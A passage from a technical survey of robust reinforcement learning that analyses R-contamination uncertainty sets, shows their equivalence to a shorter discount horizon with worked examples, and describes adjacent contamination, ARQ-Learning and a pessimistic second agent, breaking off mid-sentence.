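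*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that share one reward but act on their own observations. If each agent prepares for its own worst case, their actions may not work well together, because different environments may be worst for different agents. The paper instead defines every agent's values by the environment that is worst for the team. Contamination then requires only a small change to existing code. If there is a fail state with value zero, the minimum drops out of the target, which becomes the reward plus γ(1−R) times the team's next value. The total variation version has to train an additional function alongside the values.

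They tested both versions on controlling heating and cooling in simulated buildings. Each was trained in one environment and tested in a different season, or in a different season and climate. The table gives the average normalised reward over five training runs for three ways of combining the agents' values (VDN, QMIX and QTRAN). GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments.

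| Change after training | Method of combination | Ordinary | GroupDR | Contamination | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | VDN | 0.877 | 0.624 | 0.869 | 0.898 |
| Season | QMIX | 0.895 | 0.499 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Season | QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.508 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| Season and climate | VDN | 0.440 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 0.627 |
| Season and climate | QMIX | 0.478 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
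| Season and climate | QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.520 | 0.682 | 0.733 |

Contamination improved on ordinary training in five of the six cases, but total variation did better in all six. Some of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For QMIX under both changes, contamination scored 0.500 and ordinary training 0.478, with standard errors of 0.075 and 0.052. In a combat scenario from the game StarCraft II, Qu and colleagues added noise to the observed positions of enemy units and tried several values of R for the contamination version. The gain in win rate over ordinary training rose with R and then fell. They attribute the fall to excessive caution at high values.

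Banerjee and Tsukamoto keep the robust Q-learning update but try to start it from better initial values. They fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the whole table of worst-case values from a written description of the task, and use the prediction as the starting point. They use a separate set of tasks to estimate the likely size of the prediction error on a new task, provided that the new task statistically resembles the others. Under R-contamination, the update has a known error bound, in which the initial error is a separate term that shrinks over successive blocks of updates.

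In perturbed mazes, the predictions reduced the initial error and sped up convergence. The bound suggests that a smaller initial error helps only moderately when the agent needs high accuracy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the initial error can be at most 10. If the prediction reduces it to 1 and the initial error's contribution has to fall to 0.01, the required number of blocks drops by a quarter. Banerjee and Tsukamoto consider this bound too conservative for practical use because its noise term can outweigh the rest. They derive a tighter one from the errors they observe during training, which the agent can also use to decide when to stop.

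## What an arbitrary jump does to the worst-case value and the policy

Calling the R-contamination set overly pessimistic can mean that the worst-case value is far below anything the agent will experience, or that the agent behaves too cautiously. An unrestricted jump can lower the worst-case value almost without limit, but it affects behaviour by shortening the agent's horizon, which can make the agent less careful about hazards the designer knows about.

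### A lower value

An example environment has two states and no choices. The reward is 1 per step in the safe state and −100 per step in the disaster state. In the nominal environment, each state leads only back to itself, so with γ = 0.99 the safe state has a value of 100 and the disaster state has a value of −10,000.

Now let R be 0.01. The adversary sends every contaminated transition to the disaster state. An agent that is already there stays there, so that state is still worth −10,000. For the safe state, the robust Bellman equation becomes

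V(safe) = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V(safe) + 0.99 × 0.01 × (−10,000)

and its solution is −98/0.0199, or about −4,925. The discount weights of all future steps add up to 100. In the worst case, the agent spends about 50 of these in the safe state, earning 50, and the other 50 in the disaster state, losing about 4,975.

Much smaller values of R also have a large effect. With R = 0.001, the safe state is worth about −810. With R = 0.0001, or one jump in 10,000 steps, it is worth about 1, so contamination removes 99% of the nominal value. If the disaster state gives a reward of −1,000 per step and R is 0.01, the worst-case value falls to about −49,700.

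The worst-case value of −4,925 is realistic only if a fault or attack could move the system into the disaster state. Otherwise, it is the value of an environment that the designer considers impossible. This distinction matters to anyone who uses the worst-case value to decide whether to deploy a system, or who compares it with the value of an alternative outside the model. It matters less for choosing an action, because that choice depends only on the differences between the actions' values.

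### The policy of a shorter horizon

Let β = γ(1−R), and let W be the optimal value in the nominal environment when the discount factor is β instead of γ:

W(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p̄(s'|s,a)W(s') ]

The worst-case value V turns out to be W plus a constant c. To find c, one puts W + c into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation for the contamination set. The nominal part gives W(s) + βc and the contaminated part gives γR(min W + c). Because β + γR = γ, the total is

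W(s) + γc + γR min W

This equals W(s) + c when c = γR/(1−γ) × min W. Iyengar showed that the robust equation has only one solution, so

V(s) = W(s) + γR/(1−γ) × min W

The same actions attain the maximum in both problems, since a constant doesn't affect which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the optimal policy of an ordinary problem with the nominal transitions and the smaller discount factor β.

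In the two-state example, β is 0.9801. At this discount factor, the safe state is worth 50.25 and the disaster state −5,025. The multiplier γR/(1−γ) is 0.99, and 50.25 − 0.99 × 5,025 gives −4,925 again. In the three-state example, with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, β is 0.81 and the multiplier is 0.9. W is 1.41 at the start and 1.14 in the bad state. The worst-case value is therefore 1.41 + 0.9 × 1.14 = 2.44, as found earlier.

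The traditional interpretation of the discount factor γ as the probability of continuing helps explain the result. A contaminated transition sends the agent to the worst state whatever it did before, so its earlier choices no longer affect what follows. When choosing actions, the agent can therefore treat a jump as the end of the process with a fixed final reward. At each step, the process continues without a jump with probability β = γ(1−R). The table gives the resulting effective horizon, 1/(1−β), in steps.

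| Discount factor γ | R = 0 | R = 0.01 | R = 0.1 | R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The horizon is always shorter than 1/R steps, however close γ is to 1. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 20 steps. In the nominal environment, the later reward is worth 8.2. With R = 0.01, it is worth 6.7. With R = 0.1, it is worth slightly less than 1, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

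Two groups published the result. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved it in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that learn only from recorded data. They add the constant above to W and check that the sum solves the robust equation. The displayed lemma is less accurate than the proof, because it equates W, up to a constant, with the policy's nominal value instead of its worst-case value. In the two-state example, the nominal value is about 50 above W in the safe state and 4,975 below it in the disaster state, so the difference is not constant.

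Their contaminating distribution is also the same for all states and actions, whereas a rectangular adversary may choose a different one for each. Under uniform contamination, this extra freedom does not lower the worst-case value, because the adversary would choose the same worst state everywhere. It can lower the value for other uncertainty sets.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) state in Proposition F.1 of *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* that any robust MDP with an R-contamination set has the same optimal policy as an ordinary MDP with a reduced discount factor. They take this as evidence of the set's "limited applicability". Their own policy gradient method works for general uncertainty sets, and they compare it with Wang and Zou's 2022 method, which they call "compellingly simple" but restricted to a very limited set.

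The printed proof of F.1 omits a factor of γR in its last lines. The proof expresses the constant in terms of the extreme value of the robust problem itself, which for rewards is min V. The series in the proof sums to γR/(1−β), but the last lines print 1/(1−β). With the correct factor, the constant in the two-state example is 0.4975 × (−10,000) = −4,975, as before. The printed version would give about −502,500, although no state in the example can be worth less than −10,000. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about the policy, which holds for any constant.

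Because of this equivalence, a designer who wants only the policy can run ordinary Q-learning with discount factor β and never look up the lowest value in the table. The sample bound for Q-learning grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the horizon falls from 100 steps to 9.2, which makes the bound's leading term about 150,000 times smaller. An experiment comparing robust and ordinary Q-learning at the same γ therefore in effect compares two horizons. To show that the robust update itself helps, the experiment would have to include ordinary Q-learning at β.

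### Why the penalty gives no reason to avoid a hazard

The term γR min V is the same for every state and action. A path along a cliff edge carries the same penalty as one far from it, because the adversary can move the agent to the bottom from either. Contamination does reduce the weight of the future relative to immediate rewards, because it multiplies every difference in expected future value by 1−R and leaves immediate rewards unchanged.

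To see what an arbitrary jump can do, suppose the agent in the two-state example has two actions in the safe state. The careful action gives a reward of 1 and always keeps the agent there. The hasty action gives a reward of 2, but in the nominal environment it leads to the disaster state with probability 0.001. As before, the disaster state gives a reward of −100 per step and has no exit.

| Value of the safe state (γ = 0.99) | Always careful | Always hasty |
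|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | −719 |
| Worst case, R = 0.01 | −4,925 | −5,115 |
| Worst case, R = 0.1 | −9,073 | −9,072 |

An ordinary agent and a robust agent with R = 0.01 both choose the careful policy. With R = 0.1, the robust agent chooses the hasty policy, although that policy is far worse in the nominal environment. This agent expects a jump to the disaster state within about ten steps whatever it does, so an additional risk of 0.1% per step hardly matters, and it takes the extra reward while it can. An ordinary agent would require about 10 in extra reward per step to accept the risk, compared with about 5 for a robust agent with R = 0.01 and 0.83 for one with R = 0.1.

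A designer who raises R to make an agent more cautious may therefore get the opposite. The hasty policy is correct if jumps to the disaster state really occur at one step in ten. If they cannot occur, the agent has accepted the risks of haste to guard against a danger that does not exist.

Other uncertainty sets can also produce a uniform penalty. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) studies sets in which an adversary may add noise of limited size to each transition distribution. It proves that the worst case subtracts a penalty from each action's value, equal to γ times the permitted size of the noise times a measure of how widely the values vary across states. The penalty is therefore uniform if the permitted size is the same everywhere. Adding a constant to all values doesn't change how widely they vary,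 so by the same reasoning as above, the robust policy is the ordinary one with the original discount factor, and only the reported value is lower.

This result requires noise small enough for every resulting distribution to be valid. Kumar and colleagues call it senseless for noise to have a system "making impossible transitions", and they require forbidden transitions to keep zero probability. When an adversary can use only some of the states, the penalty can depend on the agent's current state.

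A designer can also make the penalty uneven by letting R vary. If R(s,a) is higher for actions that the simulator models badly, contamination lowers the value of an action by

γR(s,a) × [ Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') − min V ]

When R varies by state and action, an agent choosing between two actions with the same reward and nominal transitions prefers the one with the smaller R(s,a), which is the one the designer trusts more. The jump can still lead to any state, but the problem is no longer equivalent to one with a single smaller discount factor. To set R(s,a), the designer must know where the simulator is unreliable, and a single R for all states and actions cannot represent that knowledge.

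### Conditions for the equivalence

The derivation assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. If they also depend on the next state, the adversary's target may differ between actions, so the contaminated part is no longer constant and the agent can influence it. Wang and colleagues allow costs to depend on the next state in their general model, but their proof of F.1 uses costs that depend only on the current state and action.

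The agent must also be free to choose the best action in each state separately. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value is the policy's own value at discount β plus γR/(1−γ) times its lowest value over all states at β. An unrestricted optimal policy maximises every state's value at once, including the lowest, so there is no trade-off between the two terms. There may be one for a small neural network that has to treat similar states alike. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the lowest value would then have 9.9 times the weight of the starting state's value. The same ratio puts 91% of the weight in Wang and Zou's policy gradient on behaviour after a jump. For a policy stored as a full table, this weight changes the path of learning but not the best policy.

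Many tasks end in a terminal state, for instance when a robot reaches its goal or falls over. The formula treats this state like any other, so a jump can move the agent out of it. Most programs instead fix its value at zero and stop there, which exempts it from contamination. The constant γR min V is then added to the reward at every step until the end. If the lowest value is negative, this term is a penalty, and the agent can avoid further penalties by finishing sooner.

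Suppose the agent in the safe state can either continue, for a reward of 1 per step, or stop permanently and receive nothing more. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01, continuing is worth 100 in the nominal environment and 50 at discount β, so an ordinary agent continues in both cases. In the robust problem, each further step earns a reward of 1 but lowers the value by 0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 99. Continuing is worth −4,925 and stopping is worth 0, so the robust agent stops at once. If the adversary could also move the agent out of the stopped state, stopping would be worth −4,975 and the agent would continue.

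The exemption thus restores a crude effect on behaviour. It favours short episodes in general, so it helps a quick route past a real hazard more than a slow, safe one. The size of the penalty depends on the worst state in the model, even if the agent could never reach that state.

**Fail states and constraints.** Under the fail-state assumption described earlier, the lowest value is zero, so the per-step penalty disappears and only the smaller discount factor remains. The assumption doesn't hold for tasks in which failure is worse than a reward of zero, such as the two-state disaster.

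*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* uses a fail state because constraints break the equivalence in another way. The agent must maximise one worst-case total while keeping others, such as a measure of safe driving, above given thresholds in their own worst cases. Each total has its own lowest value, which depends on the whole policy. A policy that raises one of these lowest values may reduce another, so the agent cannot ignore them as it can with a single reward. The paper proves that, for general uncertainty sets, no recursion of the usual kind can both converge to the combined objective and let the agent choose the best action state by state. If all totals are zero in the fail state, every lowest value is zero, and ordinary methods work with discount factor γ(1−R).

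The designer must still set the thresholds and test the result with the original discount factor. For example, a constraint might give a reward of up to 1 per step and require a discounted total of at least 8. With a discount factor of 0.95, the highest possible total is 20, so the agent needs 40% of it to comply. With a discount factor of 0.90, the highest possible total is 10, so the agent needs 80%. This difference is the safety margin. If the designer also recalculated the threshold with the smaller discount factor, the margin would disappear, leaving an ordinary short-sighted problem.

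The paper tests this in a car-racing simulator, where the agent has to cover as much track as possible under one constraint on slow driving and one on driving at the edge. Going too far off the track is the fail state. The baseline has a discount factor of 0.95, and the two robust versions have 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to R of about 0.026 and 0.053. The paper then tests the trained policies with changes to the car's power, inertia, braking or steering angle. The policies trained with smaller discount factors met the constraints more often, and for some changes of steering angle they also earned more reward.

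None of these changes is a jump to an arbitrary state. The gains may come from the safety margin, the shorter horizon or easier learning, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Long-run average reward

A similar result holds for an agent that maximises its average reward per step without discounting. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the robust Bellman equation for this case, in which ρ is the optimal worst-case average and h(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. They study total variation sets, but the equation has the same form for contamination:

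ρ + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + (1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)h(s') + R min h ]

As they note, adding a constant to h leaves the equation unchanged. One can therefore choose the constant so that R min h equals ρ. These two terms then cancel, and what remains is

h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + (1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)h(s') ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor 1−R. An agent meant to weight all future steps equally therefore behaves as if its horizon were 1/R steps, or 10 steps if R is 0.1. Its worst-case average reward is R times the lowest state value in that discounted problem.

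In the three-state example with R = 0.1, the discounted values are 2.84, 3.56 and 2.56. The worst-case average is therefore 0.256 per step, compared with 0.3 in the nominal environment. In the two-state disaster example, the worst-case average is −100 for every R above zero, because the agent eventually jumps to the disaster state and the adversary never lets it return.

The discounted formula gives the same answer. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, proves that for compact uncertainty sets, the robust discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches the robust average reward as γ approaches 1. Multiplying V = W + γR/(1−γ) × min W by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 gives R min W, where W is computed with a discount factor of 1−R.

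This result makes the average-reward problem easier under contamination than the literature suggests. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes contamination among its uncertainty sets and rules out the usual iteration for all of them. Under contamination, however, an agent can solve the discounted problem instead, where each iteration shrinks errors by a factor of 1−R. If it needs only a policy for this set, it doesn't need the special distance measure of Xu and colleagues.

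### When a shorter horizon helps

A defender of the set could reply that a shorter horizon sometimes helps when a task is badly modelled. Model errors accumulate over the steps of a plan, so a 100-step plan may be worse than a 20-step one. This idea predates robust Q-learning. Petrik, who co-published F.1, had shown with Scherrer in 2008 that a smaller discount factor can tighten bounds on approximation error, and Jiang and colleagues argued in 2015 that it limits the number of policies an agent has to choose from.

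Hu and colleagues extended this to offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Their bound for a cautious offline method has two parts. The part due to limited data grows with 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor, so training with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 makes it about 25 times smaller. The part due to planning with the wrong discount factor grows as γ falls. At 0.95 it can reach 80 times the largest reward, while the highest possible value is only 100 times that reward, though they consider this part very loose in practice. The best γ is lower when the data set is smaller or less representative.

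The equivalence with contamination also applies to learning from recorded data. An agent trained on N recorded transitions with discount factor γ(1−R) has a performance guarantee without any other form of caution if R is proportional to 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. Four times as much data then roughly halves R. Here R measures the statistical error in the estimated transitions rather than the frequency of jumps, so it approaches zero as data accumulate.

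The experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Each training set contained 50 runs of medium quality and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table compares a discount factor of 0.99 with a lower one, usually 0.95 and sometimes 0.9, for three offline methods of the time. Scores range from roughly 0 to 100.

| Robot and random fragments | BCQ, 0.99 | BCQ, lower | TD3+BC, 0.99 | TD3+BC, lower | COMBO, 0.99 | COMBO, lower |
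|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, none | 59.6 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 26.1 | 65.5 |
| Walker, 100 | 18.6 | 52.1 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Hopper, none | 52.8 | 40.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| Half-cheetah, none | 40.2 | 42.1 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Half-cheetah, 100 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

With many random fragments, the lower discount factor raised all three methods from poor scores on the walker and the hopper. On clean data, it lowered the scores of BCQ and TD3+BC on these two robots. It raised COMBO's scores even on clean data, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in the transitions that COMBO generates from its learned model. On the half-cheetah, the discount factor made little difference, except that the lower one reduced COMBO's score on clean data. In a separate test with TD3+BC,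 the best discount factor rose with the number of medium-quality runs, as the bound predicts.

The largest gains came from an algorithm that had no specific correction for offline data, although it used an ensemble of value estimates. On a simulated robot hand, a lower discount factor raised its score from 3.6 to 97.1 for handling a pen and from 2.2 to 106.4 for opening a door, but did not help with moving an object, where the score stayed below 1.

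These results date from 2022, with three random seeds each, and they support using a shorter horizon rather than modeling an arbitrary jump. By the equivalence, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to R of about 0.04, but the experimenters only changed the discount factor and never computed a worst state. A designer with poor data can do the same and choose the horizon by testing.

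Hu and colleagues found that this form of pessimism still performed worse than the best offline methods. They attribute the gap to using a single number that affects all states and actions alike, and they suggest adjusting the discount factor for each transition.

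## Limiting jumps to neighbouring states

Under unrestricted contamination, the adversary can send the agent to the same worst state from anywhere, so the agent has no reason to avoid any particular place. Hwang and Hong keep the mixture and the single R but restrict the destination. In their adjacent R-contamination set, a contaminated transition can lead only to a state the agent could reach from its current state in one simulator step. In their drone example, wind can then push the drone to a nearby position but not across the map. They proposed the set in 2023 and published it in a journal in April 2025.

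Hwang and Hong illustrate their objection to the original set with Cliff Walking, a standard grid task in which the agent walks from a start to a goal past a cliff. A disturbance may push the agent into a different adjacent cell from the one it was heading for, but it can't send the agent into the cliff from several cells away. The R-contamination set allows that jump from every cell. Hwang and Hong also noticed that if one state is much worse than the rest, robust Q-learning adds almost the same amount to every update, "which is nothing but adding a constant". They also object to the confidence regions of Roy and colleagues, because even a small ball of deviations around the nominal transitions can give distant states a positive probability. Their proposal assumes that a transition the simulator rules out will probably remain impossible when the environment changes.

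### The restricted set and its Bellman equation

The neighbouring set of a state s contains every state that at least one action can reach from s in one nominal step:

N(s) = { s' : p̄(s'|s,a) > 0 for at least one action a }

The adjacent R-contamination set is the original set with q limited to these states:

𝒫(s,a) = { (1−R)p̄(·|s,a) + Rq : q any distribution over N(s) }

The adversary again does best by putting the whole share R on one state, but that state must now be a neighbour. The robust Bellman equation becomes

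V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + γR min over s' in N(s) of V(s') ]

The last term depends on the agent's state, but still not on its action. If every state is a neighbour of every other, the equation is the same as before. Otherwise the adversary has fewer options, so the worst-case value stays the same or rises. In the three-state example with R = 0.1, the good and bad states have only the start as a neighbour, so the adversary can interfere only when the agent leaves the start. The worst-case value of the start is 2.56, compared with 2.44 under unrestricted contamination and 2.84 in the nominal environment.

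The restriction also removes the effect of states that the designer has listed but the simulator never reaches. The fourth state with a reward of −100, which lowered the worst-case expectation from 3.10 to −6.90, no longer matters because it is not a neighbour of any other state. The worst case can be finite even when the state space is infinite. For example, if the vehicle with reward −x² at position x starts at 0 and moves at most one unit per step, it is at most t units from 0 after t steps. With γ = 0.9, its discounted total reward therefore cannot fall below −1,710, even if R is 1.

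Repeated application of the equation still converges, because taking a minimum over a fixed set cannot enlarge errors. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in every state, their lowest values over N(s) also differ by at most d. The nominal part of the equation contributes a difference of at most γ(1−R)d and the contaminated part at most γRd, for a total of at most γd. Hwang and Hong prove this with the extra assumption that every state is its own neighbour, which ensures that N(s) is never empty. The assumption is unnecessary, since every action must lead to some state.

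Grand-Clément proves that applying the robust Bellman equation shrinks errors for any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not. Rectangularity is needed to ensure that the solution is the worst-case value of an actual policy. The adjacent set is compact, and it is rectangular because the adversary still chooses q separately for each state and action.

### A short route beside a cliff

Suppose an agent starts in state s, receives −1 per step and has to reach a goal, with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1. The episode ends at the goal, which is worth 0, or in a cliff, which is worth −100. The short route leads from s through x to the goal and passes beside the cliff. The long route leads through y1 and y2 and stays away from it. All moves are deterministic, and the neighbouring sets are

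N(s) = {x, y1}, N(x) = {goal, cliff}, N(y1) = {y2}, N(y2) = {goal}

The cliff belongs to N(x) because one of the actions at x leads over the edge, even though a sensible agent would never take it.

Under unrestricted contamination, the risk of the cliff adds a penalty of 0.09 × 100 = 9 to every step before the end. State x is therefore worth −10, and the short route is worth −10 + 0.81 × (−10) = −18.1. The long route incurs the penalty three times instead of twice and is worth −24.7, so the agent takes the short route beside the cliff because it ends the episode sooner.

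Under adjacent contamination, x is still worth −10, but y1 and y2 each have only one neighbour, so the adversary cannot interfere there. They keep their nominal values of −1.9 and −1. At s the worst neighbour is x, whichever action the agent takes. The two routes are then worth

short: −1 + 0.81 × (−10) + 0.09 × (−10) = −10

long: −1 + 0.81 × (−1.9) + 0.09 × (−10) = −3.44

| Transitions | Short route | Long route | Choice |
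|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −1.9 | −2.71 | Short |
| Unrestricted contamination, R = 0.1 | −18.1 | −24.7 | Short |
| Adjacent contamination, R = 0.1 | −10 | −3.44 | Long |

The result holds for a wide range of R. Both actions at s have the same contaminated term, so the agent moves to whichever of x and y1 has the higher value. Under adjacent contamination, x is worth −1 − 90R and y1 is worth −1.9, so the agent takes the long route for any R between 0.01 and 1. Under unrestricted contamination, it takes the short route for every R below 1.

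A smaller discount factor cannot make the long route optimal either. In an ordinary problem with discount factor β, x has value −1 and y1 has value −1 − β, so the short route is better for any positive β. The equivalence between contamination and a shorter horizon therefore does not hold for the adjacent set.

A hazard also matters less from further away. For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément treats the adversary's problem as an MDP whose actions are choices of transition distribution. The adversary can therefore plan several pushes ahead, but each succeeds only with probability R. If every push moves the agent one cell closer to the cliff, an unbroken run of pushes from k cells away contributes (0.09)ᵏ × (−100) to the value. This is −9 from one cell away, −0.81 from two and −0.07 from three. Interrupted runs add to these amounts. Under unrestricted contamination, a single jump contributes −9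 from any distance.

### How ARQ-Learning finds the neighbours

An agent that learns from samples doesn't know the neighbouring sets in advance. Hwang and Hong have it record them in a table with one row and one column per state, which initially contains only zeros. Whenever the agent moves from s to s', it writes a 1 in row s, column s'. The recorded neighbours of s, written N̂(s), are the states with a 1 in its row. Their algorithm, ARQ-Learning (adjacent robust Q-learning), then updates the usual table of action values:

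Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R)V(s') + γR min over N̂(s) of V ]

The only change from robust Q-learning is the set over which the agent takes the minimum. Once the record is complete, the target is again correct on average, because the contaminated term doesn't depend on the sampled next state.

In the cliff example, suppose the agent has only walked from x to the goal. The record for x contains only the goal, and the value of x is −1, as in ordinary Q-learning. Then the agent explores the other action and falls. The record for x now includes the cliff, so the target for walking to the goal becomes −1 + 0.09 × (−100) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the next two updates for that action lower its value from −1 to −1.9 and then to −2.71. State x is now worth less than y1, so the agent prefers the long route after a single fall.

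States that the simulator never reaches don't enter the record, so their initial values cannot distort the updates as they can in robust Q-learning.

### The sample bound and the unseen neighbour

Hwang and Hong prove a bound on the number of samples needed that has the same form as Wang and Zou's bound for robust Q-learning. Its leading term is proportional to 1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ε²), where ε is the permitted error and μ is the share of time spent on the least-visited state-action pair. The proof follows Li and colleagues' proof for ordinary Q-learning and assumes a fixed behaviour policy that keeps visiting every state and action. The printed algorithm differs from this setting because it chooses actions with the policy it is still learning and draws its updates from stored transitions.

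The proof also has to account for neighbours missing from the agent's record. The agent computes the minimum of its current values over N̂(s), while the correct answer is the minimum of the correct values over N(s). Hwang and Hong split the difference into the error in the values and the error from missing neighbours. They then assume that the second error is zero, which means that the record for each state already contains a neighbour with the lowest correct value, though it may lack others. One version of the paper states the theorem without this assumption, and its proof hides the error from missing neighbours by using the recorded set even in the formula for the correct values.

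The assumption is mild in a deterministic simulator. Each action has only one outcome in a given state, so the record is complete once the agent has tried every action in every state. The proof already relies on a result that, after an initial period, the agent has very probably visited every state-action pair many times.

In a simulator with rare outcomes, some neighbouring states can take many visits to appear. Suppose the agent slips into the cliff from x with probability 0.001, whatever action it takes. After 1,000 visits to x, there is a 37% chance that the cliff is still missing from the record, and after 3,000 visits the chance is 5%. The bound doesn't include this waiting time, because it depends on how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair but not on the probability of that pair's rarest outcome. A bound without the assumption would need an additional term for the waiting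 time.

The assumption affects how fast the agent learns but not the final result, because an agent that keeps visiting every state-action pair eventually sees every neighbour. Until then, a missing neighbour can only make the minimum too high, so the agent underestimates the risk in places where accidents are rare and severe.

### Memory and the representation of hazards

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table of action values has 10,000 entries, and the record of neighbours adds a million more. Hwang and Hong regard this as the main obstacle to using ARQ-Learning on larger tasks. Each added entry is a single bit, so a million of them take up only 125 kilobytes, but for a million states the record would need 125 gigabytes.

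Much of this memory is used to store zeros. An agent could instead keep a list of neighbours for each state. In a deterministic simulator, a state has at most as many neighbours as actions, so the lists together have no more entries than the table of action values. A grid with a million cells and four moves needs at most four million entries.

When states are continuous, the record for the current state is usually empty, because a drone, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. For such tasks, Hwang and Hong replace the record with a second agent that learns to find bad neighbouring states.

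The result also depends on how the designer represents a hazard. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a widely used version on a 4×12 grid, the agent never occupies a cliff cell. A step over the edge gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, so the neighbours of a cell beside the cliff include the start but no state representing a fall. With γ = 0.99, the start is worth about −12 in the nominal environment, while stepping over the edge is worth about −112.

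The restricted set contaminates the next state but not the reward, so the adversary can send the agent back to the start but cannot impose the penalty of 100. The agent still has some reason to avoid the edge, because returning to the start wastes time. The method accounts for the full danger only if the designer makes the cliff a low-value state, as in the example above. Hwang and Hong also treat the cliff as a state when they explain the method.

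### One neighbouring set for all actions

N(s) contains every state that the agent could reach from s in one step, under any available action. From x, the adversary can therefore send the agent into the cliff even when the agent chooses the action that leads to the goal. This suits faults in which the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent chose, like the disturbed move in Cliff Walking.

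A stricter rule would let the adversary move the agent only to states that the chosen action can already reach under the nominal transitions. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) considers tasks with logical goals, such as visiting certain states again and again, and asks whether the adversary can move the agent into a given region with positive probability. If the uncertainty set limits only the distance from the nominal transitions, the adversary can always do this, for any region and in a single step. To weaken the adversary, other researchers therefore study sets that follow the stricter rule.

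*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) applies the same rule to a planner that samples possible futures. The adversary may change the probabilities of each action's nominal next states by a limited amount, but it cannot add new next states. The planner's model already includes slipping as a possible outcome of an action, so the adversary only has to make a slip more likely. The experiments use uncertainty sets wide enough to contain the true slip probability.

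In the cliff example, this rule would remove all protection. Each action has only one nominal outcome, so the adversary could not change it, and the agent would take the short route as if R were zero. Pooling lets the designer use a deterministic simulator, because the actions the agent doesn't choose show where a disturbed move could lead.

The drawback is that the adjacent set assigns the same risk to every action in a state. Suppose the agent at x can walk to the goal for a reward of −1 or crawl there for −2. In reality, walking leads to a fall 10% of the time and crawling never does, but in the simulator both always reach the goal. The true values are −10 for walking and −2 for crawling. The adjacent set adds −9 to both, which gives −10 and −11, so the agent walks. It has learned to avoid x, but if it has to pass through x, it has no reason to be careful there. To do better, the agent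 would need action-specific information, such as a larger R for walking.

### Neighbours that are possible but very unlikely

A state counts as a neighbour if its nominal probability is positive, however small. Suppose the simulator includes a one-in-a-million chance of falling from y1 into the cliff. This changes the nominal value of the long route by less than 0.0001. But the cliff now belongs to N(y1), so the adversary can raise its probability to about 10%. The value of y1 then drops from −1.9 to −10.81, below x's value of −10, and the agent returns to the short route.

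Ignoring neighbours whose transition probability is below a minimum would prevent this. The agent would then have to count transitions instead of storing a single bit for each, and the designer would have to choose the threshold. A high threshold would also exclude rare accidents, which may be the reason for wanting a robust policy.

The size of the neighbouring sets also depends on the length of a time step. A drone can travel further in a second than in a tenth of a second, so a simulator with longer steps gives it larger sets. Even with longer steps, a gust stronger than the drone's motors could carry it to a position outside N(s).

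Random noise in the simulator can remove the restriction. If the noise follows a normal distribution, every position has a positive probability density, so no natural boundary separates neighbours from other states. In the perturbed FrozenLake of Wang and Zou, any cell can follow any other, so the adjacent set built from that environment is the same as the original R-contamination set.

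## Finding the worst neighbour with a second agent

ARQ-Learning's record of neighbours is little use when states are continuous, because almost every state is new. A neural network can estimate the value of a state the agent has never visited, but it doesn't show which states are one step away. If the actions are continuous as well, a state usually has infinitely many neighbours.

Hwang and Hong avoid searching over states by adding a pessimistic agent, which they train in the same simulator on the opposite reward. The pessimistic agent starts from the robust agent's current state and takes the action that it estimates will lead to the lowest rewards. The robust agent treats the resulting state as the worst neighbour. That state is always a neighbour because the pessimistic agent reached it in one nominal step. The problem becomes one of choosing an action, which reinforcement learning can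 already handle when states and actions are continuous.

### Two agents in one simulator

At each step, the robust agent takes action a in state s, receives r(s,a) and moves to s'. The pessimistic agent takes action u in the same state, receives −r(s,u) and reaches x'. In the version for tables, called PRQ-Learning, it updates its own values by ordinary Q-learning:

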